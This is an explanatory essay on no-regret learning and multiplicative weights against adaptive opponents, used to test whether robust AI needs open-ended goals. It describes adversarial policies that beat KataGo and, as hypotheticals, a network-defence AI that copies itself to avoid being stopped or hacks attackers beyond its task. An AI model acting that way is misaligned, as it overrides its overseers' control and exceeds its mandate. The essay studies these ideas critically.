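# No-regret learning against adaptive opponents, and whether robustness requires open-ended goals

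## Repeated games, adaptive opponents and the meaning of regret

No-regret learning is a part of game theory and machine learning that studies repeated decisions. In each round, an algorithm picks one option from a fixed list and then finds out how the options fared. The outcomes may come from the weather, a market, or an opponent who knows the algorithm and is trying to make it fail. Results going back to James Hannan's in 1957 guarantee that, over enough rounds, quite simple algorithms do nearly as well as the single option that proves best in hindsight, whatever produces the outcomes.

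Those guarantees bear on the claim that an advanced AI system can cope with clever opponents only by persistently pursuing open-ended goals. A no-regret algorithm copes with them in a precise sense, though it has no plan, no model of the opponent and no aim beyond a small loss on its current task. Whether coping in this sense is enough depends on what the guarantees cover.

### Services and agents

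In the technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI can take the form of services that "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", rather than agents with open-ended goals. His standard example is translation. A better translator might draw on chemistry, history and human psychology, but the task of translating a sentence remains bounded however much knowledge the translator uses.

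An open-ended goal has no set limit on time, resources or means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to preserve itself, gather resources and improve its own intelligence, since these help with almost anything. Drexler accepts this for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but replies that such pursuits would waste resources in a bounded task. A task with a narrow subject is still unbounded if its time and means are not limited. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery.

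A system with bounded goals can still be an agent. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler counted self-driving cars among the services that are agents, because they plan, decide and act in pursuit of bounded goals. So both sides can agree that some AI systems will plan and react, but they disagree about how far-reaching those systems' goals must be.

Drexler also separates learning from performance. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that models are usually trained and then deployed, and he calls a frozen model stable because it works without modifying itself. In the 2019 report, he writes that predictable behaviour is good for safety and that developers want it anyway.

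### The trouble with being predictable

Predictability seems less attractive when a system faces an opponent. An opponent who can foresee what the system will do can rehearse against it and look for the situation it handles worst. A speaker at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) warned that attackers may learn enough about a model to trick it.

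Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained neural networks solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers could see how KataGo's network responded to any position but could not see its weights, and KataGo's play stayed fixed throughout. Training the adversaries took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and they won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings. The adversaries play Go badly enough that amateurs beat them, but they beat KataGo by luring it into blunders, such as leaving a large ring-shaped group of its stones open to capture.

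Retraining helped only partly. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a version of KataGo trained on positions from such attacks still lost 65% of its games to a newly tuned adversary. KataGo's developer then added positions from that adversary to the training data. The researchers tuned another adversary, which won 56% of games against the updated program, even when KataGo searched far more deeply than before.

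So a system in this position has to adapt its behaviour to the opponent, or somebody has to do so for it. This does not mean the system needs open-ended goals. Adaptation can be as small as raising the probability of one move after a bad result, or as large as rethinking what the contest is about and gathering resources for it. The KataGo adversaries themselves had one narrow task, though the people training them were more persistent. When a hard-coded defence blocked their first attack, they trained again and found the ring attack. The remaining questions are how much adaptation an opponent can force on a system and whether a bounded procedure can supply it.

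### The repeated game

The standard model has a *learner*, the algorithm, and an *opponent*, whoever or whatever sets the losses. There are N actions and T rounds. Each round goes as follows.

1. The learner sets a *mixed strategy*, a probability for each action.
2. The opponent gives every action a loss between 0 and 1.
3. The learner draws its action from the mixed strategy and takes the loss attached to it.
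4. The learner sees the losses of all N actions and updates.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) states the model in payoffs instead of losses. The two forms are equivalent, since a payoff of 0.8 on this scale is a loss of 0.2. Step 4 gives the learner more information than it gets in the harder "bandit" version, where it sees only the loss of the action it took.

How dangerous the opponent can be depends on the order of events. The opponent may know the learner's full algorithm and every move so far, so it may be able to work out the current mixed strategy exactly. At step 2, the only thing it doesn't know is the result of the draw at step 3.

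An opponent is *oblivious* if the sequence of losses does not depend on what the learner does. The weather, for example, does not depend on which crop a farmer plants. An *adaptive* opponent can make each round's losses depend on the learner's earlier actions. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) allows such an opponent unlimited computing power and any strategy, including ones that are not especially hostile. Although the literature uses the word "adversary" throughout, a customer who stays away after a price rise is also an adaptive opponent, even with no wish to harm the shop.

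### Matching pennies and the minimax value

Matching pennies is the simplest useful example. The learner secretly chooses heads or tails, and the opponent guesses which. The learner loses 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that the opponent gains whatever the learner loses.

Suppose the learner shows heads with probability p. An opponent who always guesses heads inflicts an expected loss of p, and one who always guesses tails inflicts 1 − p. An opponent who knows p will choose whichever guess inflicts the larger loss. The learner minimises that loss by setting p = 1/2, which limits it to 1/2. An opponent who guesses by flipping a fair coin inflicts an expected loss of 1/2 whatever the learner does. The lowest limit the learner can guarantee on its expected loss therefore equals the highest expected loss the opponent can guarantee to inflict. This number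 is the *minimax value*. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game, provided both sides may randomise.

Wang and colleagues define the exploitability of a fixed policy as the amount by which a best-responding opponent's expected result exceeds the minimax value. A learner that shows heads 70% of the time loses an average of 0.7 a round to an opponent who has noticed, so its exploitability is 0.2. A learner that flips a fair coin has an exploitability of zero, since an opponent who knows its policy gains nothing from knowing it. This weakens the general worry, because an opponent's knowledge of the algorithm does harm only where the algorithm leaves something to exploit.

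Nobody can compute the minimax strategy for Go, because the game has roughly 10^172 possible positions. A minimax strategy also doesn't exploit weak opponents. Against someone who always guesses heads, a player who flips a fair coin still loses half the rounds on average, while a learner that noticed the pattern would lose almost none.

People playing matching pennies tend not to choose as randomly as a fair coin would. In 1953 Claude Shannon described a machine that plays the guesser against a human. This bounded device exploits the player by searching their choices for certain kinds of pattern and remembering the ones it finds. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) calls the game very difficult to beat, although a player who used a real coin would break even on average. Elliott's *Online MindReader Game Utilizing Weighted Hedging Trees* describes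 a later web version, which came out of a project supervised by Yoav Freund, co-inventor of one of the standard no-regret algorithms.

Many contests are not zero-sum. Two shops setting prices both do well if prices stay high and both suffer in a price war. The learner can still compute the best loss it can guarantee, but the opponent is pursuing its own profit and may gain more by steering the learner than by hurting it. The repeated-game model also covers these cases because it does not specify the opponent's payoff.

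### External regret

*External regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. If the learner takes action aₜ in round t, and ℓₜ(i) is the loss of action i in that round, then

Regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i).

Regret here is a difference between two sums, not a feeling. Five rounds of matching pennies are enough to calculate an example.

| Round | Opponent guesses | Loss of heads | Loss of tails | Learner shows | Learner's loss |
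| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | heads | 1 | 0 | heads | 1 |
| 2 | heads | 1 | 0 | tails | 0 |
| 3 | tails | 0 | 1 | tails | 1 |
| 4 | heads | 1 | 0 | heads | 1 |
| 5 | heads | 1 | 0 | tails | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 1 | | 3 |

Playing heads in every round would have lost 4, and playing tails in every round would have lost 1. The learner lost 3, so its regret is 3 − 1 = 2, or 0.4 per round. Choosing by fair coin flips would have lost 2.5 on average, for an expected regret of 1.5. A learner that avoided every guess by luck would have lost nothing, for a regret of −1.

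The alternative behaviour in the second sum, here "tails every time", is the *comparator*. The best sequence of moves, which loses nothing in the table, would be too strict a comparator because no algorithm could keep up with it. Against an opponent who guesses by tossing a coin, every learner loses half its rounds on average, while in hindsight there is always some sequence that avoids every guess. Regret against the best sequence would therefore keep growing by an average of half a unit a round.

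An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round tends to zero. Despite the name, total regret can keep rising. If it grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it is about 10 after 100 rounds and about 100 after 10,000, while the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. *Multiplicative weights*, which keeps one number per action and shrinks the numbers of actions that do badly, achieves this kind of rate.

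Adapting is not enough to keep regret low. Follow the leader, for example, always picks the action with the best record so far. In matching pennies, it shows whichever face the opponent has guessed less often, breaking ties with, say, heads. An opponent who knows the rule can alternate between guessing heads and tails, starting with heads, and be right every time. Over T rounds the learner loses T, while always showing the same face would have lost about T/2, so regret per round stays at about 1/2. Hartline proves that every deterministic algorithm has this weakness. The opponent assigns a loss of 1 to the action the algorithm is about to take and 0 to the rest. Some action is picked in at most half the rounds, so always playing it would have lost at most T/2. An opponent with a copy of the algorithm can work out the whole run beforehand, without watching the game, much as the Go researchers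 trained against a copy of KataGo.

Follow the leader revises its choice after every round, but it does no better here than a rule that never changes, because it has no randomness hidden from the opponent. Randomness also makes the difference between oblivious and adaptive opponents matter less than it might seem to. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) gives a reduction for learners that add random noise to the actions' past scores and then follow the leader. If the noise is fresh in every round, a no-regret guarantee against oblivious opponents carries over, with high probability, to adaptive ones. The learner's mixed strategy then depends only on past losses, which the opponent set and already knows, so the opponent learns nothing more about that strategy by watching the actual moves. If the learner drew its noise once and kept it, the opponent could gradually infer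 the noise from the moves.

The definition, however, holds the opponent's guesses fixed. An adaptive opponent would probably not have kept guessing heads if the learner in the table had shown tails five times in a row. Arora and colleagues object that the comparator describes an impossible situation, where the opponent reacts to the moves the learner made while the learner makes different ones. Their alternative, *policy regret*, includes how the opponent would have reacted to the different moves. *Swap regret* changes the comparator in another way, by letting each action have its own replacement, and it matters when an opponent tries to steer the learner.

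### A relative standard

A learner can have low regret and still have high loss. If every action has a loss of 0.9 in every round, the learner loses 0.9T over T rounds, but its regret is zero. Arora and colleagues give a more perverse case, in which the opponent responds to one action by setting every loss to 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating this action suffers the maximum loss in nearly every round, but its regret stops growing because the actions it is compared with also have a loss of 1 in those rounds.

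In matching pennies, a bound on regret, which is measured relative to the best fixed choice, also gives an absolute bound on loss. Over T rounds, the opponent guesses at least one of the two faces no more than T/2 times. Always playing that face would have lost at most T/2 against those guesses, so the learner loses at most T/2 plus its regret. Whatever the opponent does, the learner's average loss therefore exceeds the minimax value of 1/2 by at most its regret per round, which approaches zero as T grows. The learner doesn't need to calculate the minimax value or know the opponent's goal.

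This works because the list of actions contains what the learner needs. Suppose instead that the actions are Go programs, all versions of KataGo, and that one adversary beats every version with the same trick. A no-regret learner choosing among them will in time lose about as often as the least vulnerable version. To do better, it would need a program that is not on the list.

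## The case that robustness requires persistent goal pursuit

Someone has to find or write that better program, and keep trying when the first attempts fail. In the Go experiments, people did this work. Several writers on AI risk argue that a capable enough system would have to do this work itself, and that any system able to do so will behave as though it wants something.

### Wanting as a pattern of behaviour

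Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), hold the best-known version of this view. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that an AI that wants something will reliably steer the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. They use "wanting" to describe this behavior, not a feeling. *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, explains that a rock that rolls downhill and stops in the first ravine doesn't want anything in this sense, but an object that kept changing course to avoid ravines until it reached the bottom would.

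Soares's version of the argument is about long tasks, such as a novel engineering project, that run into unforeseen obstacles. A system that switches to a new target at each obstacle will not reach its original one, so a system that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares therefore treats the ability to finish long tasks and wanting-like behaviour as more or less the same thing, with both coming in degrees.

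Writing a complete plan in advance would remove the need to reason along the way, but the plan would be too big. If a research project has ten steps and each can turn out in ten ways, a complete plan has ten billion branches. It takes far less work to have a reasoner decide what to do about the results that actually occur.

Part of this argument is true by definition. If wanting a target means reaching it despite obstacles, then anything that does so wants the target. The definition leaves open where the target comes from and who can change it. Suppose an engineer asks a planning program every morning for the best next step toward finishing a bridge, then takes that step. Together, the engineer and the program keep working toward the bridge whatever goes wrong. But tomorrow the engineer can ask about a tunnel instead, and the program will plan for that. Worries about AI mostly concern targets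 that people can't change this way, and showing that robustness requires such targets takes a further argument.

### Thermostats, wasps and beavers

Yudkowsky and Soares try to show why evolution keeps producing behaviour that resembles wanting. They start with a thermostat, which keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in all sorts of weather without predicting anything. If its thermometer gets stuck at 67°F, it runs the heater indefinitely.

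The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. While she was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported getting her to repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp learned after two or three rounds to take the cricket straight in. The authors suggest that a beaver can go further. It may try to stop a leak in its dam by whatever means work, looking for a different sort of twig if the first ones break.

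They argue that evolution favoured such flexibility because general strategies work against a wider range of obstacles. A driver who knows the map, rather than just a memorised series of turns, can find another route when a road closes. The gains also come gradually, so even planning far simpler than human thought is useful.

Fabre was in effect an adaptive opponent who had found a weakness in a fixed routine, but a simple rule was enough to beat him. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the quicker wasps may just have had a slightly less rigid rule for skipping steps, and a rule that makes an action less likely each time it turns out badly would also have worked. The beaver is better evidence for their view, because a new kind of leak may require a repair that isn't on any list the beaver started with. But they say they are speculating about what goes on in a beaver's brain.

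*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* suggests that some tasks need less drive than others. An AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without much tenacity, if simple drug discoveries turn out to be enough. The text describes cancer as more likely to need a deeper and more driven system, and ageing as more likely still. It cites early signs of drive in OpenAI's o1 model during a computer security exercise, although OpenAI had trained the model on general puzzles, not on hacking.

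Drexler distrusts the appeal to animals. In his 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, he argues that people expect intelligent systems to pursue their own goals and preserve themselves because every earlier intelligence came from biological evolution. An animal has to keep itself alive whatever else it does, whereas a developer can build a translation program and switch it off at night. This difference weakens the inference from animals to machines, but it doesn't answer Soares's point about obstacles, which would apply to a machine whatever its origin.

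### Why agents might out-compete tools

Yudkowsky and Soares start from what hard tasks require. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, starts from competition between tools, which only advise people, and agents, which act on their own. Half of the argument is economic. If a human overseer takes up half the time spent on each decision by a trading algorithm, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. Gwern also describes chess teams of humans and computers, in which the humans at first chose most of the moves and later chose among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as a misclick.

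The other half of the case is that an agent can choose what to learn from, which can greatly reduce the data it needs. Suppose a system must locate the boundary between two classes of points on a line, to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs roughly a thousand examples if they are chosen at random, but about ten if it can ask about the middle of the remaining interval each time. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and reached professional strength, and it became superhuman only after playing against itself.

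Gwern's Go example comes closest to addressing clever opponents. A program trained only on human games may respond badly to a strategy so poor that no human in the data tried it. Each mistake takes the program further from the positions covered by its training data, and Gwern cites a result that the accumulated error can grow with the square of time. Gwern expects an agent to do better because exploration or adversarial training will already have exposed it to such positions.

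KataGo also learned by playing against itself, and it still lost to the ring attack, so a system that generates its own experience can miss something important. The bigger difficulty is that "agency" here includes things as modest as an adaptive bandit algorithm, one of Gwern's examples, which has much lower regret than any method that doesn't adapt. It picks from a fixed list and has one task, so its success is little evidence that robustness requires open-ended goals.

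YouTube's recommendations are a stronger example. YouTube used to recommend videos with a system that predicted the next video, then replaced it with one that considered the later effects of its recommendations. The project's lead author called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the new system could lead users "toward a different state". Looking beyond the immediate result helped, although Google still decided what to reward.

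In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) applies the competitive argument to Drexler's proposal. Ngo expects AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. But he thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

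Part of Ngo's reason is that many tasks don't split neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how separate services could share that job. He also thinks that requiring every part to have a role humans understand would be very uncompetitive compared with letting training find the structure. Many services would also need similar abilities, so merging them into one system that picks up new tasks without retraining would be more efficient.

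Ngo then supposes that the services approach works anyway. The services would still need a coordinator, which may need to work over arbitrarily long periods to carry out complex plans. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the firm has no reason to keep the executive, and it may give the combined system a goal like "maximise shareholder value". Ngo argues that people will eventually be able to build unified agents that pursue unlimited goals, and that these will overtake the services because they have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves.

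This is a forecast about which designs will win, and it could be right even if bounded systems can do every task adequately. It also conflates being unified with having an open-ended goal. A single system could handle many tasks and still have a deadline and a budget for each. The shareholder goal is open-ended because the firm chose it to be, and according to Ngo, Drexler agrees that choosing such a goal would be dangerous.

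### From hard tasks to clever opponents

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a reconstructed dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth, extends the argument from agents to plans. Wentworth holds that if every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, most of the promising ones would involve acquiring resources and choosing actions for their consequences. Asking a passive system for a plan would therefore not avoid the danger, because the danger comes from what a plan must involve to succeed.

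In the discussion below the dialogue, a commenter who appears to be Ngo asks what happens to the argument if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". The same reasoning clearly fails for chess, since ordinary chess programs beat grandmasters without seeking power. So there must be a line somewhere between chess and, say, taking over the galaxy, and the argument doesn't show where it is. The commenter grants that highly agentic systems would do these tasks better, but denies that a system has to be highly agentic to do them very well.

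Another commenter suggests that competition helps to distinguish tasks that require a dangerous algorithm from tasks that don't. An algorithm that plays the stock market well might be enough to found a billion-dollar company. But building a real product in an industry full of rivals would probably require a dangerous algorithm, because one that can outwit competitors is close to realising that it could outwit humans in general.

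That remark is brief, and none of these writers sets out the adversarial case step by step. A fuller version has to add claims that they don't make.

1. A capable opponent searches for the situations that a system handles worst. Gwern says something weaker, that competition quickly exposes gaps in a passively trained model. The deliberate search is an addition here, though the attacks on KataGo support it.
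2. Nobody can list the opponent's moves in advance. Soares says this about the world in general, and about chess. The addition is an opponent who picks a move because nobody has prepared for it.
3. A system can deal with unlisted moves only by steering toward an outcome. Soares claims this for obstacles in long tasks. Extending it to every contest with an opponent is an addition.
4. Steering of this kind tends to become open-ended. Yudkowsky and Soares claim this for very capable systems, and Ngo gives commercial reasons to expect it.

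If all four hold, a system that stays robust against capable opponents will tend to acquire open-ended goals. This conclusion is also an addition.

The weakest step in the argument goes from moves that nobody listed in advance to the need for steering. The learner in the repeated game doesn't need a list of the opponent's moves. For example, a shop that chooses among five prices can track what each would have earned without a theory of what its rivals are doing. This method fails if a rival tries something new and the right response isn't one of the five prices but something else, such as changing the product. Soares's argument is strong in that case, because someone or something must work out a new kind of response.

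Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons to think that steering won't stay limited. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they point out that satisfying one preference doesn't satisfy the others. If an AI's main aim is to make one cup of coffee, but it also has a faint preference for something without limit, it will still have a reason to act after making the coffee. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they say that a *satisficing* AI, which stops once the result is good enough, is unstable because a clever enough AI might find it just as easy to build a harder-working AI and leave the job to that.

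They present the first of these as a simplification of something harder to convey. Both also assume a lot about the system, namely that it has several preferences or can build other AIs. An algorithm that picks one of five prices has neither feature, no matter how cunning the rival shops are. The worry grows with the range of things a system can do. Even for broad systems, Yudkowsky and Soares do not say that limits are impossible. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, they write that an AI that only ever extends its user's will is possible in theory, but would be delicate and difficult to build.

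### Three meanings of "persistent"

The argument seems strong largely because the word "persistent" can mean at least three things. Suppose a program defends a company's network for one night.

- It may keep updating, for example by blocking more of whatever kind of traffic has caused trouble.
- It may keep targeting the night's result. If attackers disable its filter, it looks for another way to keep the network running until morning, and then it stops.
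- It may pursue aims beyond the task. It might copy itself to other machines so that nobody can end its watch, or break into the attackers' computers a week later to prevent future attacks.

Only the last of these involves an open-ended goal. Opponents force a player to keep updating in a game like Go, but not in matching pennies, where a player who flips a fair coin has no weakness to correct. Soares's argument about obstacles supports the view that a system must keep steering toward its target, at least in long tasks. Concluding that it will also have aims beyond the task requires the separate claim that steering tends to become open-ended.

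Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that it is unfortunate that people use the word "goal" for both the drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, context-dependent targets of software. Evolved drives, he says, hold in every context and come with a deep impulse toward self-preservation. The defender that works until morning doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it is more persistent than most software but stops when its shift ends.

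Soares thinks an AI must pursue some target to do well at long tasks, but that this need not be the target its developers trained it on. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with human evolution. People who wanted hot meals and sharper axes left more descendants, though descendants were not what they wanted. Later, humans invented birth control, and satisfying their wants no longer led as reliably to descendants.

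If Soares is right, giving an AI a bounded task doesn't ensure that its aim is bounded. The network defender could do excellent work every night because some other aim requires a working network, and its record would look the same. This makes the third kind of persistence harder to rule out by watching performance, but it doesn't make that persistence necessary. An unintended aim can still be limited, as the desire for a hot meal usually is. Soares gives even less argument for the claim about bounded tasks than for the first claim, and it concerns systems whose aims emerge from training. A hand-written update rule may use a badly chosen loss, but it has no hidden second aim.

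### Tactics and strategy

Drexler answers the competitive argument by separating fast decisions from important ones. He accepts that competition will push people to give AI systems direct control where speed matters, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading, because anyone who refuses may lose. But high-level strategic decisions are less urgent and have higher stakes, and it is often unclear what counts as success. In such decisions, he argues, people can use an AI's abilities without handing over control, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

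Drexler's main example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades, yet which provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at very short notice. People can deliberate slowly over a strategy that includes very fast responses. If time is short, a decision-maker can scan a menu of good options and choose by instinct. A strategy that humans have approved can also allow great flexibility in an emergency. Drexler thinks that surprises that require a large, unplanned change of strategy at superhuman speed will be rare. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, since giving up more of it would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. Elsewhere in his report, he calls the opposite arguments "surprisingly weak".

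This answers much of Gwern's point about delay, which is strongest for trades and weakest for decisions that take months anyway. It is less convincing against Ngo's chief executive, because an executive who always accepts the AI's first suggestion has authority only in name. Gwern sees signs of this in US drone warfare, where operational pressure seems to be leading human controllers to approve decisions automatically. Drexler's guess that sudden strategic surprises will be rare is also less plausible against an intelligent opponent than against nature, because an opponent who knows that humans are slow at strategy has good reason to create such surprises.

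Drexler's arrangement still contains long-term goals, but they belong to the people who choose the strategy. The AI systems propose options and handle tasks within that strategy. So even if a successful defence needs persistent, far-sighted effort, it doesn't follow that the AI has to supply it. How much of that effort people must supply depends on how much a bounded procedure can do without them.

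## The case that a bounded learner suffices: multiplicative weights

A bounded procedure can keep its regret low against an opponent who knows exactly how it works, but only if it randomises. Hartline's opponent assigns a loss of 1 to whichever action a deterministic learner is about to take. After T rounds the learner has lost T, but those losses are spread over N actions, so some action has a total loss of at most T/N. The learner's regret is therefore at least T(1 − 1/N), which is 0.5 per round with two actions and 0.9 with ten. Slivkins (2019) states the result in this general form in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*.

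The proof holds however much memory, foresight or ambition the learner has. Even a brilliant planner with open-ended goals would lose every round of matching pennies if it chose deterministically and the opponent could run a copy of it to predict its choices.

The alternating opponent who beats follow the leader in matching pennies has to know how the algorithm breaks ties. Hutter and Poland, in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, describe a sequence of losses that beats it without any ties. One action loses half a unit in the first round, and the leading action loses 1 in every later round.

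The same rule does very well without an opponent. If each round's losses are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its expected loss stays within a constant of the best action's, however long the game lasts. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, sets the proof as an exercise. According to *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013), the rule's regret is at most the number of times one action overtakes another for the lead. With independent losses the lead soon stops changing, but an opponent can keep it changing, so that the learner repeatedly switches completely from one action to another because of tiny differences in their cumulative losses.

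### From majority votes to weights

Multiplicative weights grew out of a problem about advice. Suppose N advisers predict every day whether it will rain, and one of them is never wrong, but nobody knows which. A forecaster can follow the majority of the advisers who have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the forecaster is wrong, at least half of those advisers were wrong too and drop out. The forecaster therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or ten with 1,024 advisers.

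This method breaks down once every adviser has made a mistake. In 1994 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published a gentler version, the weighted majority algorithm. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1, each mistake multiplies that adviser's weight by 1 − ε for some small ε, and the forecaster predicts the outcome whose advisers have more total weight. Arora, Hazan and Kale prove in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* that if the best of the N advisers makes m mistakes, the forecaster makes at most 2(1 + ε)m + (2 ln N)/ε mistakes.

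The factor of 2 is a serious weakness. If the best adviser is wrong on 40% of days, the bound allows the forecaster to be wrong on more than 80%. No deterministic forecaster can remove this factor. If one adviser always predicts rain and another always predicts no rain, an opponent who controls the weather can make the forecaster wrong every day, yet one of the advisers will be right at least half the time.

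Randomising gets rid of it. The learner picks one adviser at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, instead of following the heavier side. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire called this algorithm Hedge. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), they applied an essentially equivalent algorithm to repeated games, with the learner's actions in place of the advisers.

Hannan and David Blackwell found algorithms with similar guarantees in the 1950s. Hannan's adds random noise to each action's record before following the leader, and Freund and Schapire point out that it requires all the game's payoffs in advance. Volodya Vovk introduced exponential weights independently of Littlestone and Warmuth in about 1990. Hartline notes that a version of following the noisy leader is equivalent to multiplicative weights if the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution.

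In its exponential form, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Keep a running total Lᵢ for each action i, starting at zero. This is what the learner would have lost by taking that action in every round so far.
2. Give each action the weight wᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ).
3. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights to get a probability pᵢ.
4. Draw an action from these probabilities and take it.
5. Observe the losses of all N actions and add each one to its action's total. Then return to step 2.

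The number η is the *learning rate*. A loss of 1 multiplies an action's weight by e^(−η), so a higher rate makes the learner react more strongly. At η = 0, the learner ignores its experience and always chooses uniformly at random. As η grows without limit, the algorithm approaches follow the leader.

### Four rounds of matching pennies

The arithmetic is easiest with η = ln 2, or about 0.69, because each loss of 1 then halves an action's weight. Suppose the opponent guesses heads, heads, tails, heads. The learner's expected loss in each round is the probability that it shows the guessed face.

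| Round | Weight of heads | Weight of tails | Sum of weights | Probability of heads | Opponent guesses | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | heads | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1/3 | heads | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.25 | 1/5 | tails | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1/3 | heads | 0.33 |
| After round 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.625 | 1/5 | | Total 1.97 |

Always showing tails would have lost 1, so the learner's expected regret is 0.97. Its expected loss of 1.97 is barely better than the average loss of 2 from tossing a fair coin. If the opponent guesses heads again in the fifth round, the learner will lose only 0.2 on average, compared with 0.5 for the coin.

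Round 3 shows the drawback of learning so fast. After two guesses of heads, the learner shows tails 80% of the time, so an opponent who switches to tails will probably win. An opponent who alternates from the start also does well, because the learner's expected loss is 1/2 when the weights are equal and 2/3 in the next round, an average of about 0.58. A lower learning rate fixes this but makes the learner slow to favor an action that really is better.

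### Why the regret stays small

The sum of the weights connects the learner's losses to those of the best action. Each round cuts the sum by a fraction equal to half the learner's expected loss. In the table, an expected loss of 0.5 in the first round cuts it by a quarter, and one of 0.8 in the third cuts it by 40%. A learner that loses a lot therefore shrinks the sum quickly. But the sum cannot fall below the weight of any single action, and the best action keeps a fairly large weight because it has lost little. So the learner can lose a lot only if the best action does too.

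This argument can be made into a proof for any learning rate and any losses between 0 and 1. The version here is close to the one in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006).

Let Wₜ be the sum of the weights after round t, so that W₀ = N. Let L* be the total loss of the best action. Its final weight is exp(−ηL*), and the sum is at least as large as this one weight, so

ln(W_T / W₀) ≥ −ηL* − ln N.

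Now consider a single round. Each weight shrinks by the factor exp(−ηℓₜ(i)), and action i holds a share pₜ(i) of the total, so

Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁ = Σᵢ pₜ(i) exp(−ηℓₜ(i)).

The right-hand side is the average of exp(−ηX), where X is the loss of an action drawn from the learner's mixed strategy. A standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma limits such averages. For any random X between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the average of exp(−ηX) is at most −η times the average of X, plus η²/8. If mₜ is the learner's expected loss in round t, then

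ln(Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁) ≤ −ηmₜ + η²/8.

Adding this up over T rounds gives an upper limit on ln(W_T / W₀). If M is the sum of the expected losses, the two limits together say that

−ηL* − ln N ≤ −ηM + η²T/8.

Rearranging and dividing by η gives the bound on expected regret:

M − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is large when the learner reacts too slowly, and the second is large when it reacts too strongly. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T). The bound is then

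M − L* ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

Suppose a customs post has ten lanes and one team that can inspect one lane an hour. Each hour a smuggler sends a load through one lane, and the team loses 1 if it inspected a different one. It then finds out which lane the smuggler used. With N = 10 and T = 10,000, the best learning rate is about 0.043, so each load lowers the weight of each of the nine lanes the smuggler didn't use by about 4%. Expected regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 an hour. If the smuggler uses the third lane 40% of the time, a team that always inspected that lane would miss 60% of the loads. A team using multiplicative weights, without knowing in advance that the smuggler favours that lane, would miss at most about 61% on average.

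The bound grows slowly with the number of actions. With a million lanes it would be about 263 over the same 10,000 hours, although the learner would have to keep a million totals. The number of rounds matters more. Over 100 hours with ten lanes, the bound is 0.107 an hour. For a single hour it exceeds the largest possible loss, so the guarantee doesn't cover an opponent who needs to win only once.

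The best learning rate depends on T, but a learner can run without T being set in advance by lowering the rate as it goes, using 2√(ln N / t) in round t. Seldin gives a regret bound of √(T ln N) for this version. In the customs example that is about 152, compared with 107 when the rate is set using T.

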